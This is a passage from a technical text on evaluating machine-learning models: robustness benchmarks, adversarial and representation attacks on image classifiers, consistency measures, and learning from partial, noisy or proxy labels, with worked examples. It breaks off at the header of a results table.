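A hospital can check whether a classifier's answers are consistent even without confirmed diagnoses. It alters a photograph in a way that should not affect the diagnosis, runs both versions through the model, and compares the answers to see whether the model is sensitive to that particular alteration.

Random noise shifts each pixel by an independent random amount, which tests sensitivity to meaningless variation such as sensor grain. Common corruptions, such as blur, fog or JPEG compression, imitate faults that real cameras produce, so they test average performance in plausible bad conditions. Adversarial perturbations test worst-case performance by checking whether any change within a stated size makes the model fail.

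Worst-case changes to the inputs can reduce accuracy far more than random changes of the same size. In the earlier example with 900 weak features, an adversary who shifts every feature by 0.2 reduces accuracy from 99.87% to 0.13%. If the shifts have the same size but random signs, they mostly cancel in the average, and accuracy falls only to 99.84%.

With $\hat{y}$ and $f$ as before, let $T$ be a randomly chosen corruption and $\varepsilon$ the largest change that an adversary may make. The usual measures are

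$$\begin{aligned}
\text{accuracy after corruption} &= \Pr[\hat{y}(T(x)) = y] \\
\text{flip rate} &= \Pr[\hat{y}(T(x)) \neq \hat{y}(x)] \\
\text{worst-case accuracy} &= \Pr[\hat{y}(x+\Delta) = y \text{ for every } \|\Delta\| \le \varepsilon] \\
\text{distance moved} &= \mathbb{E}\,\|f(T(x)) - f(x)\|
\end{aligned}$$

The flip rate needs no labels, which makes it attractive to the hospital. Worst-case accuracy is hard to compute because nobody can try every perturbation. An attack gives only an upper limit on it, since a better attack may find more errors, while a certificate proves a lower limit. The difference matters in practice because new attacks often quickly defeated published defences, as Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) noted in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. The distance a representation moves depends on its scale as well as its stability,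 so it is difficult to compare between encoders.

### What a small fall in accuracy can hide

Suppose a lesion classifier gets 900 of 1,000 photographs right, and 870 after the hospital blurs them. Let $b$ be the number of right answers that became wrong, and $r$ the number of wrong answers that became right, so $b - r = 30$. Only 100 answers were wrong before the blurring, so $r$ lies between 0 and 100, and the number of changed outcomes, $b + r = 30 + 2r$, lies between 30 and 230. The table shows one model at each extreme.

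| Answer on the original photograph | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Right, and the same after blur | 870 | 770 |
| Right, but different after blur | 30 | 130 |
| Wrong, and the same after blur | 100 | 0 |
| Wrong, but different after blur | 0 | 100 |

Instability is a useful warning only if errors are less stable than correct answers, and a low flip rate is no evidence of that. On 1,000 photographs, model C has a flip rate of 3% and model D has one of 23%. If the hospital uses model C and sends every photograph whose answer changes to a dermatologist, the dermatologist sees 30 photographs that the model had right anyway, and 100 errors remain among the other 970. With model D, the dermatologist has to check 230 photographs, but the model's original answers on the other 770 are all correct.

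### ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P

Hendrycks and Dietterich built two benchmarks, one to measure accuracy on corrupted images and the other to measure stability. The first, ImageNet-C, applies 15 types of noise, blur, weather and digital damage to the ImageNet validation photographs, each at five levels of severity. Researchers are supposed to test models on these images without training them on the same corruptions. Earlier work had found that the benefit of training on one kind of blur did not carry over to other kinds, so a model trained on the test corruptions would look more robust than it was.

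Some corruptions are much harder than others, so the benchmark divides a network's error by that of AlexNet, a network from 2012. If $E_{s,c}$ is the error rate on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

The mean corruption error is a network's corruption error averaged over the 15 corruption types. A relative version first subtracts each network's error on clean images, so it measures how much the network deteriorates on corrupted ones.

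Each ImageNet-P sequence has more than 30 frames in which a photograph slides, tilts, brightens or otherwise changes in small steps. The benchmark measures the flip rate, which is how often the predicted label changes from one frame to the next. Noise frames have no natural order, so it compares each one with the clean image instead. It then divides the model's flip rate by AlexNet's. Lower is better in all columns below.

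| Network | Clean error | Mean corruption error | Relative corruption error | Mean flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% | 105.0% | 58.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4% | 92.8% | 56.4% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2% | 88.6% | 52.4% |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.9% | 66.4% | 84.6% | 46.9% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2% | 80.1% | 43.2% |

ResNet-50 makes far fewer errors than AlexNet on corrupted images, but its error rises slightly more between clean and corrupted images. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that robustness itself had barely changed between the two. That may be a little harsh, since a network that makes fewer errors on clean images has more accuracy to lose. Comparing ResNeXt-50 with DenseNet-161 avoids this problem because they have the same clean error, and their flip rates still differ, at 52.4% and 46.9%. DenseNet-121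 is less accurate than ResNet-50 on clean images but more accurate on corrupted ones.

The absolute flip rates were high. As a photograph gradually changed in scale, ResNet-18's prediction changed between adjacent frames 15.6% of the time, or nearly five times per 31-frame sequence.

Improving one measure did not always improve the others. Batch normalization, a standard technique for stabilising training, made one network (VGG-19) more robust to corruptions but less stable on ImageNet-P. Adversarial logit pairing had already failed as a defence against attackers, but it cut prediction flips under ordinary changes by 41% on a smaller version of ImageNet-P.

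All these networks are now history. Later in 2019, *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (2019) already reported significant improvements on both benchmarks.

### Attacks on the representation

Most attacks try to change the predicted label. Sabour and colleagues instead made an image's representation resemble that of a different image. As *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks* (2019) describes the method, it starts from a source image $x_s$ and a guide image $x_g$ and solves

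$$\min_x \; \|f(x) - f(x_g)\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x - x_s\|_\infty < \delta$$

Here $f$ gives the values at a chosen layer, and every pixel must change by less than $\delta$. The resulting image still looks like the source. However, the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) reports that when Sabour and colleagues converted the image's internal representation back into a picture, the picture resembled the guide.

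An attack that gives two images nearly the same representation is worse for the encoder than an ordinary attack that only pushes an image across the head's decision boundary. A new head might put the boundary elsewhere, but any head that is not extremely sensitive to tiny differences will give nearly the same answer for two images with nearly the same representation.

*Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) dropped the limit on pixel changes. It took two random images and adjusted one until its representation was close to the other's. The two images still looked completely different to a person, so closeness in a standard representation does not guarantee that two images show similar things.

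Ordinary label-changing attacks also disturb how classes are arranged in the representation space. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017) measured the distance from the representations of adversarial images to those of real images in the original class and in the attacker's target class. It scaled both distances so that an undisturbed representation would average one. The distance to the original class was above one for many adversarial images, and the distance to the target class was far below one for the great majority.

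Later work connects this to neural collapse, a pattern often seen late in training in which the representations of each class cluster together and the class averages spread out evenly. According to a summary by Alqithami (2026) in *CÆNL*, Su and colleagues found that small adversarial perturbations can disrupt this arrangement in ordinary networks, while robust networks keep clean and perturbed images aligned.

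Alqithami proves that a tidy arrangement of the clean representations does not by itself indicate robustness. His example has four inputs with two coordinates each. Two belong to one class and have first coordinate 0.25, and two belong to the other and have first coordinate 0.75. A sensible encoder puts the boundary at 0.5, so an input must move 0.25 to reach it. Alqithami then adds a narrow spike to the encoder beside each input. The spike is zero at the input, so the four representations, the head's outputs and the loss stay the same. But at a distance $\eta$ from the input, the spike moves the representation across the boundary. With $\eta = 0.01$, a shift of 0.01 makes all four predictions wrong, and $\eta$ can be arbitrarily small.

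The construction needs an ever steeper encoder as $\eta$ shrinks, and Alqithami does not claim that trained networks fail in this way. But they can fail when their inputs are perturbed. In his earlier experiments on ImageNet-100, which has 100 classes of objects, two of the methods he compared classified about 71% of clean images correctly. When he ran AutoAttack, a combination of several attacks, and let it change each colour value by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255, accuracy fell close to zero.

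### Accuracy and consistency in question answering

Text can't be blurred like an image, so researchers reword it or perturb the network itself. Yadav, Harjule and colleagues did both with four BERT-family language encoders in *Assessing Reliability of BERT-Based Models on Question Answering Tasks* (2026). Each model reads a passage and a question, and a head marks the part of the passage that answers the question or leaves the answer blank. The study used 11,873 questions from SQuAD 2.0, about half of which have no answer in the passage, and 7,354 questions from QuAC, which form conversations.

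Yadav and colleagues perturbed the networks by switching off a random 10% of their units, and repeated this 50 times for every question. They scored each answer by its similarity in meaning to the reference answer, with 1 for a perfect match, and used the standard deviation of the 50 scores to measure inconsistency. Two of the models, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, each answered between 78% and 79% of SQuAD questions correctly, but RoBERTa's average standard deviation was 0.154 and DistilBERT's was 0.113.

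The contrast is more extreme across the two datasets. RoBERTa answered 75.3% of the answerable questions in SQuAD correctly, with a standard deviation of 0.140, while DistilBERT answered 8.0% of those in QuAC correctly, with a standard deviation of 0.138. By this measure the two models were about equally consistent, even though DistilBERT was usually wrong. This may be partly because of the measure itself, since two different wrong answers can be equally unlike the reference, and a model that gives different wrong answers can therefore still have a small standard deviation.

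For the test with changed inputs, a separate model paraphrased each question, and the study kept paraphrases whose measured similarity to the original was between 0.75 and 0.98. On answerable SQuAD questions, DistilBERT had the higher average score with units switched off (0.899, against 0.856 for RoBERTa), but RoBERTa had the higher score on paraphrases (0.829, against 0.792 for DistilBERT). These scores again compare the answer with the reference, not with the model's answer to the original question, so they measure accuracy after rewording but do not measure how many answers changed.

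At least one of the study's paraphrases also changes the meaning of the question. It turns "Who did Shirley leave at Oswego?" into "Who left Shirley in Oswego?", so a model that changes its answer may be interpreting the question correctly.

### When agreement implies correctness

Charts avoid this problem because a program can draw the same data in many styles without changing the right answer. In *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) generated 1,050 questions about synthetic charts and drew each chart eight times, varying the plotting software, colours, fonts and other details. They tested three open models from 2024 or early 2025 that take images and text. Agreement is the share of a model's eight answers to a question that match its most common answer.

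Between 59% and 73% of questions, depending on the model, had at least one answer that differed from the rest. Taking the most common answer raised accuracy by 5.5 to 6.1 percentage points over a single drawing. Agreement also helped predict whether the most common answer was right. Given a random question where it was right and another where it was wrong, the first had higher agreement with a probability of 0.86 for two of the models and 0.91 for the third, counting ties as half. The average log-probability that a model gives to the words of its answer was a worse predictor for two models and about equally good for the other.

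A simple argument shows when agreement can be trusted. Let $p$ be the share of correct answers that a model would give over all possible styles, and $b$ the share of its most common wrong answer. Khanbayov and Kurban call the errors diffuse at level $L$ if $b \le (1-p)/L$, which means that no single wrong answer accounts for more than $1/L$ of the errors. Whenever the most common answer is wrong, agreement equals $b$, and so

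$$\text{agreement} = b \le \frac{1-p}{L} \le \frac{1}{L}$$

Agreement above $1/L$ therefore guarantees that the most common answer is right. A majority is enough when $L = 2$, but when $L = 1$ even a unanimous answer can be wrong, because all the errors may be the same misreading.

Khanbayov and Kurban report median values of $L$ between 1.33 and 1.50 for questions on which the majority was wrong. That would put the threshold between 0.67 and 0.75, but a threshold based on the median does not cover the half of these questions with smaller values. They also write in their limitations section that $L$ has not yet been measured, so the estimates need confirmation. Agreement measured from eight draws is also biased upward. A model evenly split between two answers will show an average agreement of about 0.64, because one answer usually gets ahead by chance.

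Changing the plotting software raised the rate of disagreement by about 10 percentage points, more than twice the effect of changing any other detail. In an earlier version of the experiment, a bug caused every chart to be drawn with the same software, and agreement then appeared to be worse than log-probability on all three models.

Training a model to increase agreement among its answers can lower their accuracy. Khanbayov and Kurban fine-tuned one model on its own majority answers, without correct labels, in five separate runs. On chart types left out of training, agreement rose in every run, but the accuracy of the majority answer fell by 10.4 to 27.2 percentage points. The training had made the model repeat its mistakes more consistently. Kaya and colleagues had reported gains from a similar method on nine benchmarks, with different models and natural images, so the result does not show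 that the method always fails.

### Ignoring changes that matter

Some small changes to an input change the right answer, so maximum stability is the wrong goal. A model that gives the same answer despite such a change is excessively invariant.

A classifier can be insensitive to some input changes even when there is a limit on how far its outputs can move. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) illustrates this with linear classifiers. The largest singular value of the weight matrix limits how far an output can move, while the smallest singular value and the null space determine which input changes have little or no effect on the output. For instance, a map that sends $(x_1, x_2)$ to $(x_1, 0)$ never moves an output further than the input moved, but its output does not depend on $x_2$.

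In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested whether limited pixel changes to handwritten digits from MNIST could change which digit people see. For each of 100 test digits, they found a similar training image of a different digit, rotated or shifted it slightly to match, and then altered the test digit to look more like it, within a fixed limit on pixel changes. They also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled the altered digits, mixed with ordinary ones. When each pixel could change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new digit for 37% of the digits altered automatically and 88% of those altered by hand.

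One of the models they tested came with a proof that, for 87% of test digits, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could make it give a label different from the original. On the 100 automatically generated examples, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the people on only 63%. On the handmade examples it agreed with them 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing among ten digits. The proof was correct, but it assumed that the original label was still right after the image had been changed.

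Undefended models did better than defended ones on these examples. On examples where perturbations of up to 0.4 had changed people's answers, an ordinary network agreed with the new label 51% of the time. Five defended models agreed between 8% and 27% of the time, although some of their defences were designed for other kinds or sizes of change. When Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of networks against increasingly large perturbations, the networks that better resisted conventional attacks agreed with people less often.

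Tramèr and colleagues explain that such a model can score well on the ordinary test set by using features that are very stable and predict the label in the dataset, but have little to do with it elsewhere. In a simplified version of their example, the true label is the sign of $x_1$, which is always $+0.5$ or $-0.5$. A second feature, $x_2$, is $+1$ or $-1$ and matches the label 95% of the time in the cleaned-up dataset, but hardly more than half the time elsewhere. A classifier that uses only $x_2$ keeps its 95% accuracy under any shift smaller than 1, as long as the test keeps the old labels. Yet a shift just above 0.5 can reverse the sign of $x_1$, and therefore the true label, on every input. On MNIST, the number of bright pixels may be such a feature, since it helps to identify an 8 in the dataset and changes of 0.4 per pixel leave it intact.

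A distance measure would solve the problem if it placed every image closer to all images with the same label than to any image with a different label, but finding such a measure is as hard as the original task. Tramèr and colleagues point out that anyone who had one could classify perfectly by giving each image the label of its nearest labelled example. Training with slightly rotated and shifted digits helped somewhat, but networks trained against large perturbations still agreed with people less often than an undefended network did.

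Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which anyone had achieved strong robustness at the time, so their measurements do not show how common the problem is with natural photographs. The underlying conflict also exists in those photographs. They replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple in one ImageNet photograph, then added random noise of the same total size to the original. The noise was invisible, but a model that ignores every change of that size will also miss the pineapple.

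## Experiments with partial, sparse and unreliable labels

Almost all the accuracy figures so far depend on knowing the right answers, which hospitals, websites and laboratories often don't fully know. Suppose the lesion classifier now has to distinguish melanomas, moles and warts. With sparse labels, a dermatologist has diagnosed only 500 of 10,000 photographs. With partial labels, each photograph has a set of candidate diagnoses, such as {melanoma, mole}, one of which is right. With noisy labels, each photograph has a single diagnosis, but some are wrong. A proxy label records something easier to measure that the developer hopes correlates with the diagnosis, such as whether the patient came back within a year.

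The boundaries between partial, sparse and unreliable labels are not sharp. Cour, Sapp and Taskar (2011), in *Learning from Partial Labels*, treat an unlabelled example as one whose candidate set contains every label, although their theory barely covers that extreme. Real collections also mix several faults. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Audio Tagging under Class-wise Supervision Unreliability*, describe how people tagging sound recordings miss sounds that are there, add sounds that are not, and confuse a ticking clock with dripping water. A recording of rain half hidden by traffic may get a label of 0.6 instead of 1. The faults are also spread unevenly across classes. In FSDnoisy18k, a collection of web audio, the estimated share of wrong labels runs from roughly 20% in some classes to over 80% in others, so an average noise rate would describe few classes well.

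### How training chooses among candidates

The simplest method averages the loss over all candidate labels. *Progressive Identification of True Labels for Partial-Label Learning* (2020) warns that the false candidates can then outweigh the true one. It proposes counting only the smallest loss, so that the model has to match just one candidate. Because the model has little basis for picking that candidate early in training, many methods instead give each candidate a weight that changes gradually.

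Let $S$ be a photograph's candidate set and $p_j$ the probability that the model gives to label $j$. Training starts with equal weights, $w_j = 1/|S|$. It adjusts the encoder and head to lower a weighted cross-entropy, computes new weights from the new probabilities, and repeats:

$$L = -\sum_{j \in S} w_j \log p_j, \qquad w_j \leftarrow \frac{p_j}{\sum_{k \in S} p_k}$$

Each candidate label's new weight is the model's own probability for that label, rescaled so that the weights in the set sum to one. This update can reinforce the model's early mistakes.

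Suppose a photograph shows a mole, its candidate labels are melanoma and mole, and a half-trained model gives melanoma 0.5, mole 0.3 and wart 0.2. The weights become 0.625 for melanoma and 0.375 for mole. A gradient step changes the score of each class (its value before the softmax) in proportion to its weight minus its probability. With a step size of one, melanoma gains 0.125, mole gains 0.075 and wart loses 0.2. Melanoma, the wrong candidate, gains more because it was already ahead, and its weight rises to 0.637. If the model trained only on this photograph, melanoma's weight would approach one. The procedure in effect lowers $-\log \sum_{k \in S} p_k$, which reaches zero when all the probability lies on candidates, no matter which ones.

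If a classifier picks a false candidate label for a photograph, other photographs can correct the mistake. Cour and colleagues give an example of two inputs with candidate sets {1, 2} and {1, 3}. If their representations are close together, a smooth head will tend to give both inputs the same label, and only label 1 is in both sets. They prove that a classifier is right about an example if the example has close neighbours with the same true label, no false candidate appears in all of the neighbours' sets, and the loss on each neighbour is small enough. So the encoder has to place photographs of moles near each other, rather than group photographs by camera, before the labels can show that they are moles.

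Cour and colleagues object that schemes which repeatedly reassign labels are not guaranteed to reach the best solution. Their own loss has no weights. It raises the average score of the candidates and lowers the score of every other label. With a score of 2 for mole and $-1$ for melanoma, the average is positive even though the model has rejected melanoma. On fixed features the loss is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. With a deep network the loss is no longer convex, because the network learns the features too. Cour and colleagues used their loss to name faces in 16 episodes of the television series *Lost*, where the script lists who is in a scene but not which face is whose. The error rate was 6% with eight characters and 13% with 32.

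### When data cannot separate two labels

If annotators never offer melanoma without mole, or mole without melanoma, then swapping the two names in any model's answers never moves an answer into or out of its candidate set. The original and swapped models fit the data equally well however many photographs the hospital collects, so the hospital cannot use the data to determine which model is right.

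Cour and colleagues measure how close a problem is to this situation by its ambiguity degree, the highest probability with which any particular wrong label joins the set:

$$\gamma = \sup_{x,\,y,\,\ell \neq y} \Pr(\ell \in S \mid x, y)$$

If a model gives a wrong answer, that answer falls outside the candidate set with probability at least $1-\gamma$. Call the share of answers outside their sets the partial error. Then, on average,

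$$\text{partial error} \;\le\; \text{true error} \;\le\; \frac{\text{partial error}}{1-\gamma}$$

Liu and Dietterich (2014), in *Learnability of the Superset Label Learning Problem*, prove that $\gamma < 1$ is enough for learning if the true rule is among those the learner considers and the right label is always in the set. A learner that minimises the partial error will then find an accurate classifier, given enough data. Their formula for a sufficient number of examples contains the factor $1/\log\frac{2}{1+\gamma}$. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the formula gives more than 13 times as many examples as with ordinary labels, and at $\gamma = 0.99$ more than 130 times as many, though fewer may be enough.

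A problem with $\gamma = 1$ can still be learnable. Liu and Dietterich point out that a wrong label can accompany the right one every time without doing harm if no rule under consideration would ever confuse the two. *Lower-Bounded Proper Losses for Weakly Supervised Classification* (2021) describes a more realistic exception, in which only one of the two classes is always ambiguous. Suppose annotators always give moles the set {melanoma, mole}, but give melanomas that set half the time and {melanoma} alone otherwise. Answering "melanoma" for every mole never produces a partial error, so a learner that only counts partial errors cannot reject that answer. But if 10% of the photographs of some kind carry the single label, then 20% of all photographs of that kind must be melanomas, and "mole" is the better answer for that kind. This inference works only if the hospital knows how often its annotators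 give both labels to moles and to melanomas.

The problem gets worse when one label describes several items at once. *On Learning Latent Models with Multi-Instance Weak Supervision* (2023) considers pairs of images, each showing a 0 or a 1, with a label that records only whether the two digits differ. A classifier that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 matches every label even though it misclassifies every image.

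### Accuracy that nobody can observe

Partial labels affect testing as much as training. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 validation photographs. Of these, 600 have a single label, and the model gets 560 of them right. The other 400 have two candidates each, and 360 of the model's answers are among the candidates. The 40 answers outside their pairs are certainly wrong, but any number of the 360 could be right. Hence

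$$\frac{560 + 0}{1000} = 56\% \;\le\; \text{accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{560 + 360}{1000} = 92\%$$

Collecting more photographs of the same sort would reduce the sampling error, but the range would stay 36 points wide.

An assumption about the annotators can narrow the range. If no wrong label joins a set more than half the time, then $\gamma \le 0.5$, and a partial error of 8% implies a true error of at most 16% on average, or an accuracy of at least 84%. But we can't confirm this assumption from the candidate sets alone, because we would need the true labels to know which candidates are wrong. Asking a specialist is more dependable. Confirmed diagnoses for 100 of the 360 uncertain photographs, chosen at random, would let us estimate the overall accuracy to within about 3.5 percentage points either way.

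Both ends of the range also depend on every set containing the true diagnosis. If annotators sometimes leave it out, an answer outside the set may be right and a single label may be wrong.

### Choosing a model without correct labels

A developer who cannot measure accuracy also has trouble choosing between models. Most research on partial labels avoids this difficulty by tuning each method on a validation set with correct labels, which the problem as originally defined does not allow. In *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Partial-Label Learning Algorithms*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) ask why anyone who has such labels would not train on them. In a pilot experiment, many methods that needed little tuning gained more from training on the correct labels than from using them for validation.

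Wang and colleagues tested two measures that a developer can compute from candidate sets alone. The covering rate is the share of the model's answers that lie in their candidate sets, 92% in the example above. If wrong labels are added to the sets at random with equal probability, a higher expected covering rate always means higher accuracy. Otherwise, the covering rate can mislead. For example, if annotators add melanoma to every set to be safe, a model that always answers "melanoma" has a covering rate of 100%.

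Approximated accuracy gives partial credit. When the model's answer is in the set, it earns the probability of that answer divided by the total probability of the candidates:

$$\mathrm{AA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i \in S_i]\; \frac{p_{\hat{y}_i}(x_i)}{\sum_{k \in S_i} p_k(x_i)}$$

If the model's answers have, on average, 75% of the candidates' total probability on the 360 uncertain photographs, its approximated accuracy is $(560 + 270)/1000$, or 83%. This measure equals the true accuracy on average if the model's probabilities are right and each candidate set is equally likely whichever of its members is the true label. But the credit depends on the model's own confidence, so a model that has become confident in the wrong candidates, as in the mole example, gets almost full credit for them, and its approximated accuracy approaches the covering rate.

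To test the measures on labels from real annotators, Wang and colleagues paid workers to relabel the training images of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Ten workers labelled each image. They could tick several labels and ticked about 1.4 on average. The Aggregate version of the data combines the choices of all ten workers. The Vaguest version keeps only the largest set that any one worker gave, which quite often leaves out the right label. The table shows the test accuracy of a ResNet trained on Vaguest, for five of the methods and three ways of choosing the settings and when to stop training.

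| Method | Selected by covering rate | Selected by approximated accuracy | Selected with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward (2018) | 70.0% | 43.1% | 71.0% |
| PRODEN (2020) | 75.0% | 68.5% | 76.9% |
| LWS (2021) | 60.2% | 44.1% | 61.8% |
| PiCO (2022) | 74.1% | 68.3% | 74.7% |
| DIRK (2024) | 80.3% | 75.0% | 81.1% |

Choosing models by covering rate instead of true labels lowered the accuracy of these methods by two points or less, while choosing by approximated accuracy lowered it by between 6 and 28 points. Wang and colleagues had warned that approximated accuracy might not suit LWS, because the LWS loss does not produce calibrated probabilities. On the Aggregate data, it lowered the test accuracy of LWS from 55.3% to 26.4%. Poor calibration can therefore lead a developer to pick a worse model, even if nobody looks at the confidence values.

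The comparison also casts doubt on some of the field's apparent progress. PRODEN, one of the simpler methods, scored 85.95% on Aggregate with the covering rate, the highest of the 26 methods in that test. On Vaguest, DIRK beat PRODEN by more than five points with a ResNet, but PRODEN beat DIRK by 72.7% to 70.5% with a DenseNet. Two earlier papers had ranked the same methods differently despite using the same code, networks and datasets. Wang and colleagues attribute this to details such as how each paper split its data. *Recent advances in weakly supervised learning* (2026) repeats the conclusion that some early methods outperform many later, more complicated ones. The image datasets are small and the networks simple, so the ranking may not hold for large pretrained encoders.

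Seventeen of the 26 methods were more accurate on Aggregate than on Vaguest, although the Aggregate candidate sets are at least as large. Most methods therefore handled extra wrong labels better than sets that lacked the correct one.

### Declining to answer with partial labels

A model that cannot tell which candidate label is correct might do better to leave some inputs to a person. This approach, called selective prediction, normally uses labelled data to check when the model's confidence is reliable, but partial labels don't allow that check. *Accurate and Robust Weakly Supervised Learning with Candidate Labels* (Fuchs, 2026), a doctoral thesis from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, claims to be the first work to address this problem.

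Fuchs's method looks at the nearest training examples and combines their candidate sets using Dempster–Shafer theory, in which a piece of evidence can support a set of answers without being divided among them. In a simplified example, a new photograph has ten neighbours, four with the set {melanoma}, four with {melanoma, mole} and two with {mole}. Between four and eight of the neighbours are melanomas, and between two and six are moles. These ranges overlap, so a cautious system would refer the photograph to the dermatologist. This is the same reasoning as for the 56% and 92% above, applied to a single photograph. A method that first splits each ambiguous neighbour evenly would count six melanomas and four moles, and lose the range. Fuchs's method keeps the whole region of plausible label assignments and uses it to decide when to abstain.

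Another chapter of the thesis deals with robustness, which Fuchs considers underexplored for partial labels. The model is meant to stay reliable when candidate sets lack the correct label, when inputs differ from the training data, and when inputs are adversarially perturbed. It outputs the parameters $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_C$ of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over the ways of dividing probability among $C$ classes. The average probability of class $j$ is $\alpha_j / \sum_k \alpha_k$, and the sum of the parameters indicates how much evidence supports the prediction. With three diagnoses, the parameters (1, 1, 1) and (50, 50, 50) both give each diagnosis an average probability of one third. The first set fits a photograph unlike any in the training data, and the second fits a familiar kind of lesion for which the three diagnoses are equally likely. An ordinary softmax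 output, which gives only one probability per class, would be the same in both cases.

Fuchs tested the method under each of the three conditions and concludes that this richer output improves robustness. However, the network does not automatically distinguish between the two kinds of doubt. It has to learn to give small parameters for unfamiliar inputs, and the encoder may map an unfamiliar photograph close to familiar ones, as happened in the adversarial attacks on representations.

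### What wrong labels do inside a network

A single wrong label is harder to handle than a set of candidate labels, because nothing marks it as doubtful. Fan and Li (2026), in *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise*, studied how wrong labels change a network's layers. They replaced between 20% and 80% of CIFAR-10's labels with random ones and examined ResNet-18 at four depths, from layer 1 near the input to layer 4 near the head.

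They first compared the gradients that correct and corrupted labels produce on the same images. As the noise rose from 20% to 80%, the difference, relative to the size of the correct gradient, grew from 1.57 to 2.05 at layer 1 and from 1.83 to 3.83 at layer 4. The wrong labels therefore changed the gradient much more at the deeper layer.

Next they computed a prototype for every class, the average representation of its members, once with the correct labels and once with the corrupted ones. They counted a mislabelled image as flipped if its representation was closer to the prototype of its wrong label than to that of its true class. With half of the labels corrupted, 29.0% of the mislabelled images had flipped at layer 1 and 99.7% at layer 4, the last layer. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the shares were 28.3% and 98.9%. These results cover only images whose wrong labels the network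 had trained on, and don't imply that new images flip as often.

Linear probes suggest that the damage extends to new images. As the noise rose from 20% to 80%, the probes' accuracy on test images, averaged over the four layers, dropped from 72.4% to 60.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 42.8% to 28.5% on CIFAR-100.

This matters for methods that try to repair labels with the network's own predictions. They typically train on a mixture

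$$\lambda \times \text{given label} + (1-\lambda) \times \text{model's proposed label}$$

where $\lambda$ is high if the given label looks clean, usually because the network fits it with a low loss. A network can also reach a low loss on a wrong label by memorising it. Fan and Li found this on CIFAR-100N, which has real mistakes by human annotators. Among the images whose labels looked cleanest, the model's proposal agreed with the given label 99.7% of the time but was correct only 74.7% of the time. About a quarter of the labels that looked clean were therefore wrong, and the model repeated nearly all of them. It made 19.2% of its proposals on these images wrongly and with high confidence.

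Fan and Li weight the given label and the model's proposal separately. The label gets a weight $a$ between zero and one, and the proposal gets $(1-a)\,b$, where $b$ grows with the model's confidence. With $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.1$, the older scheme would give the proposal 80% of the weight. The new scheme gives the label 0.2 and the proposal 0.08, so the label keeps most of the influence and the image as a whole counts for less. Adding this weighting to four existing methods raised average accuracy on artificially corrupted labels by 0.6 to 1.2 points. The modest gain is unsurprising, because confidence is a weak check on a model that confidently repeats mistakes. Fan and Li do not treat confidence as proof that a proposal is correct.

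### Calibration with few labels

Measuring calibration takes more labels than measuring accuracy, because each confidence bin needs enough examples of its own. If 100 labelled test photographs are spread evenly over ten bins, each bin holds ten. This is the earlier case in which chance alone produced a gap of about 0.11, so a real calibration error of 0.05 would be very hard to detect. The gap due to chance shrinks to about 0.04 with 1,000 photographs and about 0.01 with 10,000.

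Candidate sets cause a different problem, which more photographs do not solve. If the model whose accuracy is only known to be between 56% and 92% gives every answer a confidence of 0.74, its calibration error could be anywhere from zero to 0.18.

Developers with few labels often let the model label the remaining examples, which can worsen calibration. In the version of label repair that Fan and Li describe, the proposed label is the average of two networks' predictions, sharpened by raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results to sum to one. With $T = 0.5$, probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 become 0.84 and 0.16. If the networks were right 70% of the time at that confidence, training on the sharpened target would push their confidence 14 points above their accuracy without adding any evidence about the images. Checking the model against labels it supplied would not reveal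 the problem, because every answer would count as correct.

### Proxy labels in gene-perturbation data

A proxy label can be measured exactly and still mislead if its relation to the inputs changes between the laboratory and the place of use. Shoeibi, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift*, looked for this problem in data on CRISPR-Cas13d, a tool that biologists use to destroy chosen RNA molecules in living cells. They wanted to know how strongly the perturbation affects each RNA transcript (a copy that the cell makes of a gene). Nobody had measured that directly, but they had sequencing data, which shows how abundant each transcript is.

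The data came from two human cell lines, HEK293FT and K562. HEK293FT was measured two and seven days after the cells began producing Cas13d, and K562 only on day 2. Each of the 251,955 transcripts was one example. Its features were the logarithm of its abundance and its rank among all transcripts in the sample. Its proxy label was the change in HEK293FT between day 2 and day 7. Shoeibi and colleagues computed this label once and used it in every test, so only the features differed.

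They ran three tests, always training in one setting. The within-domain test trained on 80% of the HEK293FT transcripts at day 2 and tested on the other 20%. The cross-cell-line test trained on K562 at day 2 and tested on HEK293FT at day 2. The temporal test trained on HEK293FT at day 2 and tested on day 7. The scores are the rank correlation $\rho$ between predictions and labels, and

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

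which is one for perfect predictions, zero for always predicting the average label $\bar{y}$, and negative for anything worse than that.

| Model | Within domain | Across cell lines | Across time |
|---|---|---|---|
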